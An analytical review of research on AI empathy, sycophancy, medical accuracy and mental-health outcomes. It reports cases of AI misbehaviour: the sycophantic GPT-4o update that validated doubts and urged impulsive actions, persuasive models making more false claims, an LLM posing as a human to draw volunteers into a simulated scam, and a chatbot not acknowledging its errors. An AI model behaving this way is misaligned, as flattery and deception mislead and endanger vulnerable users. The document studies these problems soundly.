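In April 2025, OpenAI gave approval too much weight in an update to GPT-4o, a model in a product that 500 million people used every week. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

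According to OpenAI, the updated GPT‑4o went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to OpenAI focusing too much on short-term feedback.

According to the longer account, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes, which looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

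The checks before release mostly looked good. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The best real-world evidence for the approval view is an OpenAI model that became more sycophantic after the company gave more weight to users' approval. Users in a trial approved of the result. This was not a clean experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment, without separate results for each change. OpenAI's account also counts against a crude version of the view. If the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, then reward training can reduce sycophancy as well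 as increase it, depending on what it rewards.

### When validation is the right reply

A reply can be kind without being sycophantic, though critics of sycophancy can make all kindness sound suspect. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) distinguishes validating an emotion from endorsing the user's interpretation of events. In an invented example, someone writes that a friend forgot their birthday and must secretly hate them. "That must have hurt" validates the feeling, while "You're right, a real friend would never do that" endorses the interpretation on very little evidence. Both replies sound warm, so a reader rating empathy could easily score them equally.

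The distinction matters most when the user's beliefs are badly wrong. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) examined conversations with users who were either deluded or distressed. Repeated emotional validation was associated with fewer safety interventions, to about the same degree in both groups. Empathy became harmful to deluded users in particular when models kept accepting their premise. But emotional validation and acceptance of the premise are hard to separate in practice. Among open-source models, 73–81% of the validating turns in delusional conversations also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm. Desmond Ong's warning to the Association for Psychological Science was accordingly about validating language "in the wrong context".

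Most messages in the blind comparisons called for the first kind of validation. It is reasonable for someone who finds a lump to fear cancer, and training a model to tell them so is useful, whatever the raters' motives were.

### How recent models score

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials went well. Researchers also now have better ways to measure sycophancy. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, three LLMs were able to use the new scale to reliably distinguish sycophantic chatbots from challenging ones.

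The problem persists despite better measurement. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported tests of 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message increased inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. This figure does not show how often models agreed inappropriately without a profile. Conversations that revealed someone's personality also increased inappropriate agreement, even when they came from a different person, while a long stretch of impersonal analysis slightly reduced it. The increase matters for emotional support because a chatbot that people confide in regularly will often have this kind of information about them.

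### Separating training from human text

Thornton's account of AI empathy as a synthesis of human empathy is compatible with the approval account. Models could learn comforting phrases from human writing, and training for approval could determine how readily they use them. Some results from Shi and colleagues fit this combination. A prompt that demanded strong emotional connection raised GPT-4o-mini's score on the counselling test from 3.67 to 4.73 and the small Llama model's from 3.47 to 4.69, with no further training. Both gains are more than three times the 0.33 that Qwen gained from the empathy reward. The models could already write more empathically than they did by default. But all of them had been trained as assistants, so the results don't show where the ability came from.

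To find out, researchers could make four versions of one base model and have them answer the same posts at the same length:

- the base model, with a few good human replies as examples in its prompt
- the base model after further training on replies written only by people
- that second version after preference training with ordinary raters
- that second version after reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers.

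The second version's training data must exclude AI-written replies, because they would carry over the effects of another model's preference training. Readers would compare replies from all four versions with human replies, without knowing the source of each. If they rated the first two versions as empathic as the third, human text would be enough to explain AI's lead. If the lead appeared only in the third version, and grew as preference training continued, training for approval would be creating it. The fourth version would show whether any reinforcement learning has the same effect.

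Half of the posts should come from people who are mistaken about something, so that agreeing with them conflicts with giving good advice. The researchers could then repeat the preference training with raters who catch most errors. In the worked example, if 80% of raters spotted the mistake instead of 40%, the warm, wrong reply would win only 43% of the time, but a warm, correct reply would still beat a plain one 62% of the time. If the approval account is right, the retrained model should stay warm but be much less sycophantic.

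## Whether people notice when a well-rated answer is wrong

Training a model on people's approval makes it more truthful only if those people tend to notice mistakes. Likewise, AI's high ratings are a sign that its answers are good only if readers mark down wrong ones. Otherwise, a model can score highly and still be wrong quite often.

Researchers can measure three things about an answer:

- Rated quality is how good, complete or trustworthy readers say the answer is.
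- Perceived accuracy is how correct readers believe it to be.
- Checked accuracy is how correct it turns out to be when someone compares it with the evidence, or when experts assess it.

Suppose an LLM tells the person with the lump behind one ear that such lumps are never serious. A relieved reader might believe the answer and give it the top rating for quality, though any doctor would call it wrong. To find out whether people notice mistakes, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and check whether readers rate them lower. Most blind comparisons of empathy were not designed to do this.

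### Patients and doctors judging the same answers

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists and three patients compared human and AI answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. The human answers came from a popular Chinese guidebook written mostly by specialists, and GPT-3.5 generated the AI answers in September 2023. The evaluators did not know which was which and preferred ChatGPT's answer 48.4% of the time.

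The patients rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate than the doctors' (P < 0.001), while the specialists rated the doctors' answers as more accurate (P = 0.02). Averaged across both groups, the ratings were almost equal, at 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors. The patients' result is statistically stronger. The researchers dismissed another difference, with P = 0.03, because they had run several tests, and by that standard they would probably have to dismiss the specialists' result too.

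ChatGPT's answers may have seemed more accurate because they covered more. Both groups rated them as more complete (4.21 on average, compared with 3.88), and answers rated as more complete were usually rated as more accurate too (r = 0.76). But a thorough answer can contain serious mistakes. ChatGPT sometimes mistook the names of common drugs for the scientific names of mosquitoes, and its replies did not acknowledge the error when the researchers questioned it.

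The specialists know more about the disease, but they did not check the answers against medical guidelines. Two of the six evaluators also said they had begun to recognise the two writing styles, so the specialists may have favoured answers that sounded like a colleague's.

Yan and colleagues also report that the patients found the doctors' answers more empathic and that the specialists saw no difference. If so, the doctors should have the higher average across all six evaluators, but the published averages are 4.06 for ChatGPT and 3.99 for the doctors. Either the averages or the description must be wrong, so this result can't show whose answers seemed more empathic.

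A much larger study covered 4,257 online consultations between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, gave the patients' messages to GPT-4 and compared its replies with the oncologists'. They separated requests for explanation, such as what a scan result meant, from requests for help with treatment decisions. Three other oncologists judged accuracy, 20 people with cancer judged trustworthiness, and both groups judged empathy. The empathy averages below come from the published counts.

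| | Explanations: doctors | Explanations: GPT-4 | Decisions: doctors | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate (oncologists' verdict) | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| At least moderately trustworthy (patients' verdict) | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Empathy from 1 to 5 (oncologists' verdict) | 2.48 | 4.01 | 3.13 | 3.43 |
| Empathy from 1 to 5 (patients' verdict) | 3.70 | 3.64 | 3.94 | 2.56 |

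GPT-4 was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the doctors on explanations and 1.1 points less accurate on treatment decisions. These gaps don't support the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 matched the doctors on explanations but not on decisions. The paper gives P values of 0.39 for explanations and below 0.001 for decisions, but a chi-square test on the published counts gives about 0.001 and 0.09, which nearly reverses the conclusion. There is still some reason to worry about decisions, because 54 of GPT-4's replies contained errors that could harm the patient, compared with 28 of the doctors'.

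People can trust an AI answer too little as well as too much. The patients trusted GPT-4's explanations as much as the doctors', although the oncologists found more errors in GPT-4's. On decisions, GPT-4 was almost as accurate as the doctors, but the share of replies that patients found at least moderately trustworthy was 43 percentage points lower for GPT-4 than for the doctors.

The patients may have had good reason to dislike GPT-4's advice on treatment. Many of the doctors already knew the person writing to them, while GPT-4 had only the messages. When someone with a history of breast cancer reported persistent back pain, GPT-4 attributed it to the muscles and bones, whereas a doctor would have considered whether the cancer had spread. The patients also found GPT-4's advice on decisions much less complete than the doctors', though the oncologists found the two about equal.

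The empathy ratings cast some doubt on studies that rely on health professionals as raters. The oncologists thought GPT-4's explanations were far more empathic than their colleagues', but the patients saw almost no difference and clearly preferred the doctors on decisions. This result needs repeating, because there were only 20 patients and they were all judging replies to other people.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

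The most direct way to test whether readers notice errors is to sort answers by accuracy first. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. They then selected 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 by doctors.

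In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each read ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Readers' judgement | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly above the doctors' answers on all four measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Length can't explain the scores, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words. In a separate experiment, readers guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time.

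Readers trusted the accurate AI answers only slightly more than the inaccurate ones, by 0.20 points (d of about 0.21). At that effect size, an accurate answer would get a higher trust rating than an inaccurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That difference is far too small to protect someone who sees only one answer.

The "low accuracy" answers may not all have been bad, however. An answer fell into this group even if three physicians said it might be accurate and the fourth said it was. The four physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians judged AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much lower. Some of the answers that the public supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been rated low only because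 the physicians were biased against AI.

Shekar and colleagues nevertheless call the advice potentially harmful, though they did not establish this for each answer. A stronger test would use answers with a definite error, confirmed by experts who did not know who wrote the answers. The readers were also not the patients, and someone with the symptoms might read more carefully or be more eager to believe good news.

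### When persuasive models make more false claims

Medical studies usually involve a few hundred answers, but for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims that LLMs made while trying to change people's political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their views with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

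GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and 36% to 42% of its effect remained a month later.

The researchers then looked for what made models persuasive. Among models with the same conversational training, one built with ten times the computing power shifted opinions by about 1.8 points more. Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.4 points. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, ahead of telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. In general, models that made more factual claims persuaded more, by roughly 0.3 points per claim.

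To see whether the claims were true, the researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Several of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
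|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The reward model in the third row resembles those developers use in preference training, but it predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind instead of how much they would like it. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. It was not told to mislead anyone, but the replies it chose contained slightly more false claims.

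Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining the most persuasive options would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, even though it would make more inaccurate claims. About seven of its 22.5 checkable claims per conversation (30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one of 5.6 (16%) in the average condition.

After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that making more inaccurate claims made a model more persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive either, but that test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that people respond to the amount of evidence they hear, and a model that gives more evidence gets more of it wrong. Participants also said they learned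 more from conversations with more claims.

Persuasion is an indirect measure of perceived accuracy, because someone can doubt a statistic and still find the argument convincing. The persuaders were all LLMs, so the experiments can't show whether human campaigners would have been more truthful. But inaccuracy did not reliably make a model less persuasive to the people talking to it. In the experiments that matched the arguments, AI messages still seemed more likely to be true, which suggests that fluent wording may be part of the reason.

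People can also misjudge whom they are talking to. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the friendly early stage of an investment scam by having 22 volunteers text for a week with two strangers, both presented as human. One was a person and the other was an LLM. The volunteers trusted the LLM more, and 46% installed an app when it eventually asked them to, compared with 18% when the person asked. Prada (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that they also sent the LLM about 80% of their messages.

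Those percentages amount to about ten and four of the 22 volunteers, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. But the volunteers put more trust in the partner that falsely claimed to be human. They trusted it because it was attentive, which is also much of the reason AI gets high empathy ratings.

### When high ratings go with better answers

Readers who can't spot errors come to little harm if errors are rare, and AI's accuracy has risen quickly since GPT-3. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the company's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

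Both the system and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests step by step before settling on a diagnosis. Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts. The physicians were generalists, and a hospital would normally send such hard cases to specialists. EconoTimes (2026) points out in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* that the cases were also simulated, so the result did not establish that patients would do better. Even so, someone with a puzzling illness would usually be right to trust this system's diagnosis over a generalist's.

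Older models were often close to doctors in accuracy too. In the cancer study, more than 90% of GPT-4's replies were fully accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals rated GPT-3.5's replies to patients as more empathic than doctors' replies, with no significant difference in accuracy. That experiment used only ten replies from each source, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, these results don't support the idea that AI replies get high ratings by being pleasing but wrong.

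Better accuracy also helps people who never check anything, because

share of answers that mislead = share that are wrong × share of errors that readers miss.

If readers miss four out of five errors, they will be misled by 16% of the answers from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and by 4% of the answers from one that is wrong 5% of the time. Improving the model therefore cuts the harm by three-quarters, even if readers get no better at noticing errors.

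Ratings would barely change if a model's error rate fell from 20% to 5%. Suppose that readers notice one error in five and take two points off the answer when they do. The worse model would lose an average of 0.08 points per answer (0.20 × 0.20 × 2), and the better one would lose 0.02. That difference of 0.06 is much smaller than GPT-4's lead of about half a point over crisis responders for compassion, so a slightly warmer model could be wrong four times as often and still score higher.

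The diagnostic results therefore can't explain the empathy ratings, and we can't use those ratings to identify which models diagnose well. Training a model to be warm can even increase its errors. Accuracy also depends on the task. In the political conversations, the share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points higher for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-3.5, a much older and smaller model. Patients choosing between two chatbots need to know how accurate experts found each one's answers to questions like theirs.

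### Expert checking

The obvious remedy is to have an expert read the AI's answer before it reaches the patient. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 20 primary care physicians, in an experiment described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to invented patient messages and could edit them before sending. Four of the drafts contained significant errors:

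- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five noticed the error in the child's case. One physician corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

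These were qualified doctors doing the task that is supposed to make AI drafts safe. The researchers suggest that the doctors' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, checkers will miss a larger share of errors as models improve, though patients could still be better off because fewer errors reach them. With errors in four of 18 drafts and 65% of them missed, about 14% of replies would reach patients with an error. If only 5% of drafts contained an error and doctors missed 90% of them, 4.5% of replies would.

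Physicians might also have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies in a hurry. To find out how much the drafts contributed, researchers would need to give the same messages to similar physicians without drafts.

In everyday practice, health workers seem far less willing to send what the AI wrote. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI drafts over about ten months. Better prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20%. In other hospital trials, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

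Frequent editing is reassuring only if it removes the dangerous mistakes. A doctor may shorten a draft and make it friendlier without noticing that it misses a blood clot. Tone also influences which drafts staff accept. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that physicians leaned towards concise, neutral drafts, while support staff were more receptive to warm ones. Some of the people responsible for checking drafts may therefore be more likely to accept a warm one.

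Careful checking also takes time. An analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), suggests that correcting an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply. In Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says that AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one". Such drafts are hard to check because their wording doesn't show where the mistakes are.

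Hospitals could measure how many mistakes their staff catch in drafts by occasionally inserting a known error and stopping the message before it reaches the patient. They would then not have to assume that a reply is safe because a person signed it.

### Labels, sources and stated uncertainty

A warning helps if it lowers trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, 100 people read answers labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, regardless of their real source. Readers trusted accurate AI answers less when the label mentioned AI than when it named only a doctor, but the label made no significant difference to their trust in inaccurate ones.

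That result comes from about 33 people per label, and the researchers did not report a direct test of whether the label's effect differed between accurate and inaccurate answers. Still, there is little reason to expect a general warning to help people tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones, because the warning is the same for every answer. Patients still have good reasons to want to know that an AI wrote to them, even if knowing doesn't help them find its errors.

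Cited sources and statements of uncertainty could in principle do better, because they can differ from one answer to the next. Neither Shekar and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested them as remedies, so their results offer only indirect evidence. That evidence is discouraging for sources, because participants in the political experiments found models more convincing when the models made more factual claims, even though many of the claims were false. References might likewise make an answer more convincing to readers who never open them.

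Hedging helps readers only when it is about something that is actually uncertain. One HealthTap user asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered "No" and explained that the usual treatment is to drain the air around a collapsed lung. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". The error probably came from confusing the condition with the lung disease emphysema, which this surgery does treat. A reader could easily take the hedge as a sign of good judgement.

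Researchers could test both remedies with a set of right and wrong answers of similar length and tone. Each reader would see the answers plain, with sources, or with a statement of the model's confidence. The main measure would be the gap in trust between right and wrong answers, which was only 0.20 points for the GPT-3 answers. A remedy that lowered trust in all answers equally would make readers more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

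### Correcting the answer instead of the reader

It may be easier to make models more accurate than to make readers more suspicious. In the political experiments, training models to imitate persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no significant effect on persuasion. So models can become more accurate without becoming less convincing, but developers who look only at how people respond would have no reason to prefer the more accurate version.

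Automatic checking is also promising for factual claims. The version of GPT-4o that scored the political claims agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, and a similar system could check an answer before the user sees it. That system would still need testing on medical advice, where the error is often an omission, such as failing to mention that back pain could mean a cancer has spread.

Software has been much less successful at detecting misplaced trust. Three widely used safety filters flagged none of the scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues ran through them. The researchers think this is because the messages looked harmless, as friendly and supportive messages usually do. Fact-checking would have helped little, since the main falsehood was that a person was writing the messages.

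## Whether well-rated replies help the people who receive them

A reply can be correct and well liked without helping anyone much. Ratings describe the message rather than outcomes, which are changes in the person, such as feeling calmer ten minutes later, having fewer symptoms of depression after a month, or still having friends to call after a year of confiding in a chatbot. Researchers know a fair amount about effects in the first few minutes, less about effects over a course of treatment, and very little about effects over longer periods.

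### The first few minutes

*Empathy on Demand* (Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand, 2026) compared replies to people who had received abusive comments on social media, from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die". The replies came from 604 laypeople, 216 mental health professionals and four LLMs. Another 431 people then imagined receiving one of six such comments from a stranger and asking for help. Each read a reply by GPT-4o, one by a professional and one by a layperson, and rated how each reply made them feel from 1 to 7.

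| Rating | GPT-4o | Professionals | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Felt able to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Overall well-being | 5.43 | 3.99 | 4.43 |

These participants imagined themselves as the target, but nobody had actually insulted them, so they were somewhere between recipients and onlookers. The results were much the same among the 239 who had experienced online harassment, though they too were responding to an imagined comment.

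The coping score is another rating of the reply, not a measure of how well participants coped afterward. Participants judged statements such as "This response helps me to make a plan of action and follow it." They did not rate their ability to cope before reading, and nobody followed up with them later. GPT-4o's three averages are almost identical, so participants may have been giving their overall impression of the reply each time.

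The LLMs' replies suggested an average of 5.6 ways of coping, compared with 1.3 in the human replies, which would raise the LLMs' ratings on a question about plans whether or not the plans were good. About 65% of the LLMs' suggestions involved tackling the problem, for example by confronting or reporting the harasser, while 75% of the laypeople's involved avoiding it, for example by ignoring or blocking the harasser. In one published reply to a severe comment, GPT-4o drafted a polite message to send back to the harasser before it mentioned blocking and reporting, while the professional recommended only blocking and reporting. Writing back might shame the harasser into stopping or might encourage more abuse, and we can't tell which from the ratings.

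The University of Manchester's studies measured how people's feelings changed as well as how they rated the messages. AI messages helped more than human ones with anger and fear, but not with sadness. The studies involved 1,233 people and everyday situations, such as missing out on a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, covers four of the five studies.

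In those studies, adding or removing validation made no difference to how helpful people found the messages, but specific, practical suggestions made people feel better, whether they came from an AI or a person. The validation that opens nearly every AI reply may therefore bring less relief than the advice that follows it. This could also explain the result for sadness, since people can usually do less about a loss than about an untidy house. Sarah Walker, one of the researchers, points out that a friend who suggests a walk can also come along.

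Validation may still make people more receptive to advice. Li and Shih (2026), in *Managing Anger*, asked 1,208 people to recall something that had angered them at work, then offered them reappraisal, or help seeing the situation differently. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a chatbot that also expressed empathy scored 3.8, compared with 3.45 for one that kept to the facts. People thought the empathic chatbot was more expert and felt more connected to it. The best results came from people who believed they were talking to a human expert.

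Another experiment compared talking to a chatbot with writing in a journal. The chatbot relieved anger and fear more than the journal did, but not sadness, according to PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*. The pattern matches the Manchester studies, but a journal is a less demanding comparison because it can't reply. The experiment shows that some people feel better after talking to an AI, but it didn't compare the AI with a friend.

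Knowing that the listener is a machine can even help. In six studies with 3,341 people, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people worried less about being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a human, which in turn improved their well-being. The AI label lowers empathy ratings, but it may have a benefit that those ratings don't measure. For example, someone ashamed of a debt or a relapse might tell a chatbot about it before telling another person.

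### A course of treatment

Treatment trials measure symptoms over weeks, so their results depend less on a single pleasant message. One of the best known, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot trained on dialogues between expert therapists and patients. The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some used Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts and could continue for another four without them. The others joined a waiting list.

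Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the average reductions among Therabot users as 51% for symptoms of depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures may include improvement that would have happened without Therabot, because people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway. If depression symptoms had fallen by 20% among people on the waiting list, for example, Therabot could account for only 31 of the 51 percentage points. More importantly, symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list, in all three groups and after both four and eight weeks.

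Participants rated their working relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. But the trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, which offers no attention, no daily prompts and no reason to expect improvement, so it can't show whether Therabot's empathy helped or whether a workbook with daily reminders would have done as well. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times. Most chatbots that people confide in have no such supervision.

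*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI therapy app with ordinary ChatGPT and with no treatment. For three weeks, 44 people used the app, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbots did better than no treatment by similar amounts (d = 0.47 for the app and 0.44 for ChatGPT). On a second depression scale, and on measures of anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot did significantly better than no treatment.

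The app did no better than ChatGPT on any measure, so the trial found no benefit from its therapeutic structure. But with so few people, the researchers could have missed a difference of up to about 0.4 standard deviations. Only 39% of the app's users completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect a chatbot to help may report fewer symptoms.

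Pooled results are less impressive than Therabot's. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI. The average effect on depression was g = −0.21, where a negative number means fewer symptoms. At that effect size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen person in a comparison group about 56% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.41 to −0.02, but a more cautious calculation widened it to −0.46 to 0.04, a range that includes no effect. The effect on anxiety was −0.14 and not statistically significant. Only two of the 20 trials had a low risk of bias.

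Generative chatbots seemed more empathic than rule-based ones, but they did not form a stronger therapeutic relationship than other conversational programs. Yesil concludes that their generative part is still "an unproven active ingredient". If perceived empathy were a major cause of recovery, the chatbots that seemed more empathic should have had a clearer advantage.

Another meta-analysis looked only at chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to identify and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found an effect of −0.40 across ten studies of depression. Across eight studies of anxiety, the effect was −0.03 (confidence interval −0.15 to 0.09), which rules out all but a very small average benefit. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety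 or depression* (Shroff, 2026) also found no benefit for either condition around the time of birth. Overall, chatbots seem to help somewhat with depression, but there is little evidence that they help with anxiety.

### Does it matter who writes the therapist's messages?

None of these trials directly compared AI with human therapists. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial that did, with the same crossed design as the best label experiments. The researchers recruited 263 adults with social anxiety for a nine-week online CBT programme. In four of the six groups, participants received weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the rest. A fifth group completed the programme without feedback, and a sixth stayed on a waiting list.

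Average scores on a social anxiety questionnaire fell from around 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and to about 26 with therapist feedback. The researchers found no measurable effect of who actually wrote the feedback, or of who it was labelled as coming from, on symptoms, adverse effects or how strong participants felt the relationship was. About three in four participants had expected better results from a human. Some wrote back to the AI that nobody had ever understood them so well.

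This trial is the best evidence so far that AI-written support can work about as well as a therapist's, but it does not show that the two are equivalent. If the six groups were equal in size, about 88 people received each kind of feedback, so the trial could have missed a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations. That difference is larger than the average effect on depression in the review that Yesil summarises. The researchers plan a bigger trial to test equivalence.

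The programme itself may also have produced most of the benefit, leaving little for the feedback to add. A comparison with the group that received no feedback would show how much the feedback contributed, but the university's account doesn't include that group's scores.

The study was a weaker test of the label's effect than it looks, because participants didn't always believe the label, and a label they doubted couldn't help or harm them much. When asked to guess who had written their feedback, they leaned towards AI unless a therapist had written it and they had been told so. A psychologist also checked every AI message before it was sent, though none needed changes.

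### Good empathy but uneven therapy

In the study described by PsyPost, 65 university students with mild or moderate distress each had one full 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second AI model tracked the time and the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next stage. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which assessors also use for human therapists. Scores can reach 66, and 40 is the usual threshold for competence.

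The chatbot scored 40 or higher in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. It did better than those therapists at expressing empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively, but worse at identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own discoveries and adapting the treatment to them. A reader comparing single comforting messages would mostly see the skills the chatbot was good at.

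The comparison with human therapists depends heavily on which studies it includes. *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* reports that the chatbot scored significantly lower than therapists overall (d = −0.30). It was about level with therapists in the six best studies (d = −0.08) and clearly ahead of those in five studies of medium quality (d = 0.52). Therapists in the remaining six studies must therefore have scored much higher than the chatbot, perhaps because those studies used weaker methods. The assessors also knew they were scoring an AI, and they used a scale designed for recordings, which include tone of voice.

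High scores on such a scale don't guarantee recovery either. Arthur Herbener, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that observable skill "is not the same as clinical effectiveness". He also suggested that AI may need new assessments that account for its tendency to affirm users, because treatment often involves challenging a client's beliefs.

Average improvements can also hide rare but serious harm. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer people to help. Small trials can't show how often such failures cause harm. If none of n people comes to harm, the true risk could still be as high as about

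3 / n

with 95% confidence. Kuta and colleagues recorded no safety incidents among the 104 people assigned to a chatbot, which is compatible with a risk of up to 3%. They had also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, so the risk could be higher among people who are more unwell.

### Weeks and months of use

Some people talk to chatbots for company rather than treatment, and a chatbot that comforts them every evening could leave them with less reason to see friends. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested this by assigning people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play a game. Over three weeks, Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly make people more sociable or more isolated, but it provides little evidence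 about people who have relied on one for a year.

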